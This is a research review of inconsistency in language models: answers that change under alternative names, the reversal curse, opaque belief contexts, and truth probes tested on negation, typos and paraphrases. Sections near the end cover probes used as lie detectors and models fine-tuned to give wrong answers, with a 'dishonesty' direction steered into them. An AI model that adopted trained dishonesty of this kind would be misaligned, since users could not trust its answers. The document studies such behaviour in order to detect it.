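Models' consistency scores depend as much on how difficult the test is as on the type of task. According to *LogiConBench* (2026), the best models score above 95% on earlier tests of logical consistency. In its own hardest task, models must find the combinations of true and false labels that a list of statements allows. The best of 14 models got 34% of the problems exactly right.

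## Swapping names and reversing identity statements

Models often answer a question correctly when it uses one name for a thing and incorrectly when it uses another. A model trained on "A is B" may also be unable to infer "B is A". It is less clear whether models detect when swapping names changes whether a sentence is true, as it can after a phrase such as "Lois believes that".

### Other names from Wikipedia

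Wikipedia redirects readers who look up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". It labels many of these redirects by type, such as initialism, pseudonym or misspelling. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used them to build RedirectQA, a test set of 14,672 facts covering 16 relations, such as occupation and place of birth. The test set has 15,888 pairs of questions. One question in each pair uses the article title and the other uses a redirect, but the rest of the wording and the correct answer are the same.

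Some redirects are not alternative names. The title of a book can redirect to its author, for example. The team therefore chose 33 types of redirect by hand and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Redirect | Article title | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | Stevland Hardaway Judkins | Stevie Wonder | 8,667 |
| Spelling variants | J M Coetzee | J. M. Coetzee | 4,928 |
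| Common errors | Christian Ronaldo | Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 |

A few redirects belong to more than one group. The team removed redirects that matched the main English name of something else in Wikidata, but some ambiguity probably remains. The first group includes nearly a thousand surnames without first names, and a model that answers about a different person with the same surname has not made the kind of error the test is meant to measure.

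### Which names change the answer

Nishida and colleagues tested ten pretrained models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters and three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini). All of these are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

Every model got some facts right under one name and wrong under the other. Spelling variants caused the fewest of these flips, alternative names and abbreviations caused the most, and common errors generally fell in between. Initialisms were especially hard. Long forms of a name were easier, possibly because they often contain the familiar words. Larger models in the same family tended to be more consistent, though there were exceptions. A second wording of the questions produced much the same pattern.

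Replacing the title of a Wikipedia article with another name for its subject made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. Pythia-12B, a pretrained model from 2023, correctly called David Guetta a DJ but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. It wrongly gave baseball as the sport of José García Castro but correctly gave soccer for Pepillo II, his other name.

Exact counts are available for Pythia-12B from a pilot study, which added redirects to the PopQA questions:

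| | Correct under the article title | Incorrect under the article title |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under the redirect | 4,285 | 608 |
| Incorrect under the redirect | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other in 23.7% of the pairs. When the redirect replaced the article title, the model got 40% of the questions it had answered correctly wrong, and corrected only 8% of its wrong answers. Some of the corrections are probably lucky guesses, but guessing alone would produce about as many new errors as corrections, so it can't explain why new errors outnumbered corrections by 2,213. The 23.7% figure applies only to this model and this set of questions, and it counts facts about people with many redirects several times.

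Inserting a name into a template can also affect the answer by making the sentence ungrammatical. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, compared Czech templates filled with uninflected names to fluent machine translations of the same facts. Llama-2-7B ranked the correct answer first for 57.9% of facts with the templates and 67.0% with the translations. The effect is probably smaller in English, where names seldom change form.

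### Frequency of the name and of the thing

A model might store what it learns about Pelé separately under each of his names. In that case, only text that calls him "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" would help it answer questions that use that name. Or it might store facts about him so that it can retrieve them equally well from any of his names. Then the total number of times the training text mentions him would matter, but not how those mentions are divided among his names.

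Nishida and colleagues tested these possibilities on the ten pretrained models, whose training text is public. They used a program that links each mention in a text to a Wikipedia article. With it, they counted how often each thing appeared in the training text under any name, and how often it appeared under the name used in the question. For the OLMo 2 models, they estimated the counts from a tenth of the documents.

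Well-known things tend to have well-known names, so the two counts rise together. To separate their effects, the team computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related once a third is held constant. Let $E$ be the logarithm of the thing's total frequency, $S$ the logarithm of the name's own frequency, and $A$ the model's accuracy. The partial correlation between total frequency and accuracy is

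$$\rho(E, A \mid S) = \frac{\rho_{EA} - \rho_{ES}\,\rho_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ES}^2)(1-\rho_{SA}^2)}}$$

where each $\rho$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the quantities. Swapping $E$ and $S$ gives the partial correlation for the name's own frequency. These are the results for the largest model in each of two families:

| Model | Names in the questions | Total frequency, name's frequency held constant | Name's frequency, total frequency held constant |
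|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Article titles | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Redirects | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Article titles | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Redirects | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For redirects, the name's own frequency and the total frequency across all names both help predict accuracy. The effect of total frequency is hard to explain if a model stores facts separately under each name, and the name's own frequency shouldn't matter if the model stores facts only by the thing named. The results fit a model in which a fact learned under one name is partly available under others. A model could do this by storing the fact under the most common name and learning weaker links to it from the other names.

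For article titles, the name's own frequency adds almost nothing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The published figures for Pythia-12B imply a correlation of about 0.83 between the two frequencies for these titles, so small counting errors could make the effect of one look like the effect of the other.

All of these effects are small. A partial correlation of 0.148 accounts for about 2% of the remaining variance in accuracy. The analysis also excluded every name that the linking program never found in the training text, which left only 4,284 of the 30,560 fact-name combinations for the Pythia models. Among redirects that occurred more than ten times, total frequency still predicted accuracy in all ten models, but the name's own frequency remained statistically significant only in the four OLMo 2 models. The evidence against models storing facts separately under each name is therefore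 stronger than the evidence against them storing facts only by the thing named.

### The reversal curse

Swapping names tests whether a model can still use a fact when the person or thing it concerns is called by another name, while reversing an identity statement tests whether the model can use the identity in both directions. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on such a statement in one order could not answer questions that required the other order.

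They invented people and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so that the models could not have met the facts before. One group of 30 facts always put the name first, and another group of 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. After this training, the team asked about the first two groups in new wordings. GPT-3, in its largest version of 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

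| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Exact matching doesn't explain the zeros, because in four sizes of GPT-3 the correct name was no more probable after its description than a random name from the training data. Llama-7B also failed on reversed questions, and training the smallest GPT-3 model on 40,000 documents did not help.

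The same models could reverse a statement in the prompt, but not one they had learned during training. When the prompt contained three solved examples and the fact in one order, all four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% on the reversed question, apart from one score of 96.7%.

Berglund and colleagues suggest a reason why models fail to reverse statements they have learned. When training adjusts a model to predict B after A, it may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but that step doesn't reward adding information about A to the representation of B. People also find it harder to recall sequences backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in models.

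Failing to reverse a statement counts as an inconsistency only if the reversal is valid. "Daphne is a director" doesn't imply that any given director is Daphne. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" is not always the proper inverse of "A is B". Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions meant to fit only one person.

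### Celebrities and their parents

The same team looked for the effect in facts GPT-4, a 2023 model, had learned in ordinary training. GPT-4 named the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the team asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

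The 33% covers only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so it should be compared with 100%, not 79%. The questions also differ in difficulty. "Tom Cruise" almost certainly means the actor, but several women may be called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama-1 models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child, which supports the reversal curse as an explanation. However, nobody outside the companies knows which orders of the names appeared in the training data, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

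### What later work has changed

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, once normally and once with its words in reverse order but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

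Another possible remedy is to change what the model predicts. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, which is trained to fill gaps in text, is immune to the curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, show that this immunity depends on which words the training hides. After training to fill gaps in the invented celebrity facts, BERT-large answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly. Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model, scored 45.0% when each training passage came after a copy of itself with some words hidden, and close to zero with ordinary next-word training.

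When the team stopped hiding the names that answered the reversed questions, both models fell to 0%. Gap-filling helps because hiding the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of ..." makes the model predict the name from the description, which trains it to answer the reversed question. The improvement doesn't show that the model works out the reverse by itself.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably determine whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to some other fact. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The results fit that conclusion, but the activations came from points where the model was about to produce different words, so they should be some distance apart anyway. The classifier could also have missed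 a more complicated relation between the two.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, left the training method alone and added statements that are true by definition. For each of 100 invented couples, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on three facts:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
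- The name of Bob is Bob.

They then asked for the wife of Bob. Accuracy rose from about zero to about 50%. Simply adding "The name of Alice is Alice" to the original fact did not work.

Ma and colleagues also analyse a much simpler model with one layer. Let $f(y)$ be the model's score for the answer $y$ when the question asks for Bob's wife. The margin between Alice and another woman, Carol, is

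$$h = f(\text{Alice}) - f(\text{Carol})$$

If training includes only the husbands, the margin is exactly zero, so the model does not favor Alice. Adding the identity statements makes the margin positive. The proof assumes that the model already encodes how the two relations are connected, by representing "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

The added statements contain no new facts about who is married to whom, but they come close to training the model on the answer. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" already has the right relation and the right answer, so the model only has to replace "Alice's husband" with "Bob", which refers to the same man. The 50% therefore measures how often the model made that swap. A common error was to repeat the name from the question, saying that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when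 they were three tokens long.

These two experiments from 2026 trained fairly small models on narrow sets of new facts. They explain how the reversal curse can arise and how training can reduce it, but they don't show how often it affects the strongest current models. A large model may answer in both directions only because it has read the fact in both orders.

### An artificial language with fixed meanings

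So far, every swap should have left the answer unchanged. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, wanted to find out whether models can also learn when context matters. They began with an artificial language in which they controlled all the meanings. It has two basic symbols, T for true and F for false, which combine through "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\neg$). For example, $((\neg T) \lor F)$ is false. Each expression means the same wherever it occurs, which the paper calls strong transparency.

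The team trained two small models from scratch on 819 million equations such as $(T \land F) = (F \lor F)$, in which both sides have the same truth value. One model predicted tokens from left to right like GPT-2, and the other filled in masked tokens like RoBERTa. The training data never gave the truth value of a sentence directly.

They then tested the models in two ways. First, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether two new sentences given to the model had the same truth value. Second, without a probe, they had the model complete an equation with T or F, which required it to evaluate a sentence. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both tests.

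The left-to-right model succeeded on the probe test only with the right kinds of equation in its training data:

| Equations in the training data | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| a = b | 50.5% |
| a = b and b = a | 50.3% |
| a = b, a = a and b = b | 92.7% |
| All four | 98.8% |

Wu and colleagues stress both symmetric pairs, such as "a = b" and "b = a", and reflexive statements, such as "a = a". Their results suggest that the reflexive statements matter far more. Symmetric pairs achieved nothing on their own but added six points once reflexive statements were present. People seldom write reflexive statements such as "corgis are corgis" because they have little reason to. In a similar experiment by Ma and colleagues, trivial identities also helped a model use informative ones, but the plain form of the identities failed.

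### Meanings that depend on context

Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that whenever $(\neg T)$ is joined to another expression, every T in that other expression means false. For example, $((\neg T) \lor (T \lor F))$ is true under the original rules because of the second T, but false under the new ones. A similar rule applies to $(\neg F)$. They trained new models on the changed language and repeated the tests.

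| Model and test | Fixed meanings | Context-dependent meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Left-to-right, completing an equation | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gap-filling, probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Gap-filling, completing an equation | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Context-dependence made the language harder to learn for the left-to-right model and apparently impossible for the gap-filling model, at least with this amount of training. The results with fixed meanings also show that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. The gap-filling model evaluated sentences with 95.4% accuracy, yet the probe found nothing in its activations, and a more flexible probe reached only 63.8%.

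### Sentences about what someone wants

"Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, if she doesn't know that they are the same man. Philosophers call such a sentence frame referentially opaque. Wu and colleagues tested how GPT-2-XL (2019) and BERT-large (2018) represent these frames. Both models are old, so the results are now of historical interest.

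The test paired names with descriptions instead of with other names, and used verbs such as "wants", "hopes" and "dislikes" instead of "believes". "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" did not, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. The team used only facts for which the model could complete a sentence such as "The official language of Laos is known as ...".

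A probe classified these simple pairs perfectly, but it could do so just by recognizing the verb. The team therefore joined an opaque clause and an ordinary clause in every sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed only one of them, so the probe had to identify which clause contained the swap. Its accuracy fell close to chance, at 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, and it labeled most pairs equivalent. In a comparison without a probe, the models' representations of two sentences were also about equally similar whether the swap followed an opaque verb or an ordinary one.

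Both models reached almost 100% after further training on enough labeled examples, although 10,000 were too few. They may have learned the distinction or found some other pattern in the generated sentences.

The near-chance scores do not establish that the models were insensitive to opacity. The probe received one summary of each sentence and had to locate a small change inside it, which might be difficult even for a model that handles opacity well. The experiments with the artificial language had already shown that a probe can miss information that a model can use. The labels are also debatable. "She wants to meet the first person in space" can mean that she wants to meet a particular man who happens to fit that description. On that reading, the swap preserves the truth of the sentence. Wu and colleagues expect that people without training would often call the opaque pairs equivalent.

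### When a changed answer shows a difference in meaning

As in the whistle-pig example, a model that answers differently about Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento may not have learned that they are the same man. Unless a model has learned that two names refer to the same thing, a changed answer when they are swapped is not evidence that it treats them as different in content.

Nishida and colleagues checked for this connection by asking Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" The model said yes to 33.4% of the true pairs and 28.9% of the false ones, so its answers barely depended on whether the names matched. Many of its changed answers may therefore come from not knowing that the names match. However, a pretrained model may also be poor at yes-or-no questions in general. Pythia-12B accepted only 30.5% of the true spelling variants, even though spelling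 variants seldom changed its answers about facts.

Wu and colleagues' filter has a different weakness, because it checked only that a model could get from "the official language of Laos" to "Lao". The reversal curse shows that a model can do this and still be unable to get from "Lao" back to the description, so passing the filter doesn't show that the model treats the two expressions as interchangeable.

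A better test would state the identity in the prompt, since even GPT-3 could reverse identities it had just been given. The prompt could use invented names and say that Mara Venn and the masked singer are the same person, but that Tom doesn't know this. If Tom has met Mara Venn, then he has met the masked singer, so the model should accept the swap. But if Tom believes that Mara Venn is shy, it doesn't follow that he believes the masked singer is shy, so the model should reject the swap. Asking both questions would reveal whether a model always accepts or always rejects swaps.

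## Measurements inside the model

When a model answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, its answers alone don't show why. The model might have a stable representation of the fact that some wordings fail to bring out, or the representation might change with the wording. Researchers try to separate these explanations by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Their results support the first explanation for negation, though in a limited sense, and the second for typos and unusual word order. The results provide little evidence about ordinary paraphrases.

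### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a single statement is true, whereas Wu and colleagues' probes compared pairs of sentences.

To build a probe, researchers collect statements with known truth values, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole statement. Then, without changing the model, they adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

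Many probes are linear, which means that they compute

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

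The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher output than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true statement has the higher output in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

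Researchers can train a probe on the original wording and test it on another to learn whether the direction stays the same. They can also train a new probe on the new wording to learn whether true and false statements are still separable at all. The new probe can succeed even when the original one fails, because rewording may move the information to a different direction without destroying it.

A high score could also come from the probe's flexibility. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* using statements about animals. Four kinds of probe scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights, so the high scores come from the model's training.

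### A search that assumes consistency under negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question.

CCS writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$), and records the activations for both. The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". It then trains a probe to minimize

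$$L = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all the pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the easy way out of answering 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The formula doesn't include which answers are correct, so the probe sorts the answers into two groups without identifying the true one. Burns and colleagues therefore scored it under whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

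Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. Its accuracy also varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points instead of 6.1. This suggests a representation that is steadier than the answers, although part of the difference may come from how CCS was set up. It was trained on all the prompts for each dataset, and a separate average was subtracted for each prompt, which removes part of the effect of wording before the probe is applied. Neither step was used for the models' own answers.

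A test with misleading prompts gives somewhat better evidence. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. Most of the models coped, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Those CCS results came from the part of the model that reads the input. In the part that produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the answers did. So a representation can be stable at one layer and not at another, and "does the representation shift?" may have no single answer for a whole model. (The prefix may not have misled the model in the intended way, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect.)

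### Probes that fail on negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used LLaMA 30b to test whether such probes had really found truth. Their first probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers, modelled on earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained these probes on labelled affirmative statements about several topics and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy at the fourth-last layer. Guessing would score about 50%.

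| Test statements and training data | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, after training on other topics | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Negated, after training on affirmative statements about other topics | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Negated, after adding the affirmative statements on the same topic and negated ones from the other topic | 56.8% | 62.9% |

The probe's accuracy of 37.3% is clearly below 50%, so it must have ranked statements backwards, as it would if its outputs partly reflected the claim without the "not". If "not" had only pushed all the outputs up or down, the probe would have labeled everything true or everything false and got about half right. BERT's completion of "Birds cannot" with "fly" similarly fits the claim without the negation.

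Levinstein and Herrmann find the last row especially damaging because the probe had trained on the affirmative version of every fact in the test. I would put less weight on it, if only because the training data contained about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones, so a probe could ignore negation almost completely and still fit most of the data.

Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes, trained on statements and their negations, did no better. They reached nearly the lowest possible loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this. It may have failed partly because the probe behind these figures had a hidden layer and could use differences that remain when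 the two averages match, although they report similar outcomes with other settings.

They also argue that consistency under negation can't single out truth, whatever the probe. For a statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \land P) + \Pr(\neg x \lor \neg P) = 1$$

so a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" satisfies the consistency requirement as well as one that tracks truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a related criticism. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question and assumes that the next most prominent is knowledge, which it need not be. Labels don't fully solve the problem either, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled, and those are mostly statements that people commonly believe.

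### One direction or two

*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation for the failure on negated sentences. It describes two directions in a model's activations. One, $t_G$, points from false to true for all statements. The other, $t_P$, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. In a simple form of this idea, the activations for a statement are

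$$h = m + \tau\, t_G + \tau\pi\, t_P$$

where $m$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $\pi$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Among affirmative statements, true and false then differ along $t_G + t_P$, so a probe trained only on those learns that direction. Among negated statements they differ along $t_G - t_P$. The probe's ability to rank negated statements depends on the product of the two:

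$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the result is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, which would explain scores below 50%. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can isolate $t_G$. *Truth is Universal* uses this principle to build a classifier that separates simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

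Bao and colleagues asked whether the problem shrinks as models improve. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
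| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is plausible, but an AUC above 0.5 is a very weak test. A probe that transferred nothing to negated statements would pass on about three of the six topics by chance, so passing on four is weak evidence by itself. Passing on none is more informative, since it suggests that the probes tended to rank false negated statements above true ones. In the formula, $t_P$ would be the longer direction in Llama-2-7B and the shorter one in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

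A direction learned from affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even when another direction works for both, so failed transfer doesn't show that a model has no common representation. Bao and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models and not in the probes. Failed transfer does show that the easiest direction to find in affirmative sentences depends partly on their form. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also met the same low standard on statements joined by "and" or "or".

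### Typos, Yoda and translation

These studies mostly trained a probe on one kind of sentence and tested it on another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained and tested new probes on the altered text, which shows whether rewording itself makes true and false statements harder to separate.

The researchers used ten open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, and four sets of statements or question-answer pairs. They altered the statements by inserting one to five typos in each, adding stray punctuation marks, negating them, rearranging them in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), or machine-translating them into French and Spanish.

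To measure how far each change moved the text from what a model had learned to expect, they used perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right\}$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the statement's tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity stands in for unfamiliarity because most companies don't publish their training text. For OLMo, whose training text is public, it had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the statements' word sequences appeared there.

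With the original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated simple true statements from false ones with an AUC of at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda-style word order lowered the AUC, roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. The AUC fell about as steeply on exam questions the model normally answered correctly as on the full set, so gaps in the model's knowledge can't fully explain the drop.

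The steepness of the fall varied enormously between models. These are the slopes of AUC against perplexity, where a more negative number means a faster fall:

| Model | True-or-false statements | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

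Haller and colleagues call Llama 3.1 70B the least robust model, but the slope they use is a poor way to compare models. It divides the fall in AUC by the rise in perplexity, and perplexity is computed separately with each model. If misspellings raise perplexity less for a strong model than for a weak one, the same fall in AUC gives the strong model a steeper slope. The paper also calls the slopes standardized, yet a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't be lower than −1, so their scale is unclear. The evidence that AUC falls as perplexity rises is much stronger than the evidence for the ranking of models.

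Translation lowered the AUC more than the other changes did but barely affected perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the drops in AUC. Errors by the translation program may have contributed. *Truth is Universal* found the same two-direction structure in German statements, which suggests that translation doesn't always disrupt the representation.

Linear and non-linear probes separated true from false statements equally well with and without negation. Haller and colleagues also asked the model whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies, but this measure got worse under negation. They infer that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probe, not from the model's representation.

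The probe results show only that the activations encode whether the underlying claim is true, not that the model has computed how "not" changes the claim's truth value. Every statement in the negated set contained a negation, so a newly trained probe could detect whether the underlying claim was true and reverse its output, without combining the claim with the "not". The model did have to combine them when asked whether the statement was true.

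### A direction that fails on paraphrases

Haller and colleagues left out ordinary paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that change the text enough while keeping its meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested paraphrases, but on artificially trained models.

Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five open models, then trained one further on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe classified activations as coming from the "honest" or "dishonest" copy. Such a probe can succeed by recognizing the copy without detecting truth. An ordinary truth probe avoids this problem because it compares a single model's activations on true and false statements.

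| Model | Original questions | MMLU questions | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.54–0.56 |

The paraphrases replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or came from translating a question into another language and back. All three kinds brought the AUC close to chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the surface wording of the training questions. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't show that a probe has found anything about meaning.

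The MMLU results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The direction worked almost perfectly on the MMLU questions, which share neither wording nor subject with most of the training questions. A direction tied to the wording of TruthfulQA should have failed there first. One of the paper's stated limitations suggests another explanation. The original computing environment was lost, so the copies used for the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from the original ones. A direction that distinguishes one pair of copies might not distinguish another, even on identical questions.

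A control experiment makes this more likely. Zolfaghari trained pairs of copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The probe's direction overlapped little with the "honesty" direction, but the result shows how easily a probe can identify a copy. Testing the original questions on the same copies as the paraphrases would show how much of the drop comes from wording.

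### Lost or merely unexpressed

The negation results suggest that the model internally represents whether a negated statement is true but fails to express this in its answers. Probes newly trained on negated statements were as accurate as before, while the model's own answers became less accurate. This also fits the behaviour of models that reply "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, since they evidently retain the fact but fail to apply the "not".

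With typos and strange word order, however, even a probe trained on the altered text separated true from false less well, so some of the information had become harder to extract or had disappeared. We can't tell which from poor probe performance alone. For example, Wu and colleagues' gap-filling model evaluated sentences correctly even though a probe on its activations detected nothing.

Bao and colleagues also sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of a set of trivia questions and filtered them with a truth probe. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of those were correct. By these figures, the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones. This apparent evidence of hidden knowledge may be an effect of random sampling, which sometimes picks an answer to which the model assigns a low probability. The probe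 may have rejected such answers rather than detected facts that the model could never have produced. A fairer test would compare the probe's results with the model's most probable answers.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Probing requires access to activations, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests on the strongest commercial models.

### What changing the activations would add

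A probe can show that activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses that information to answer. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or invest according to them. Following Harding (2023), they propose that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

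Testing for use means changing the activations and watching the answer. The simplest method adds a multiple of the probe's direction during processing:

$$h' = h + \alpha\theta$$

If larger values of $\alpha$ make the model more likely to call a statement true, and equally large changes in random directions don't, the model probably uses the truth direction. Bao and colleagues did not run this test, but they cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in which one kind of truth direction had a strong causal effect.

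Zolfaghari added the "dishonesty" direction to the honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which raised its rate of wrong answers from 53% to 80%. Subtracting the same amount should have made the model more accurate, but it raised the rate to 78%. Most of the altered outputs that Zolfaghari inspected for this model were meaningless repetition, so the change had apparently damaged the model's ability to write. With only 60 questions per setting, the effects in the other models were too small and irregular to interpret.

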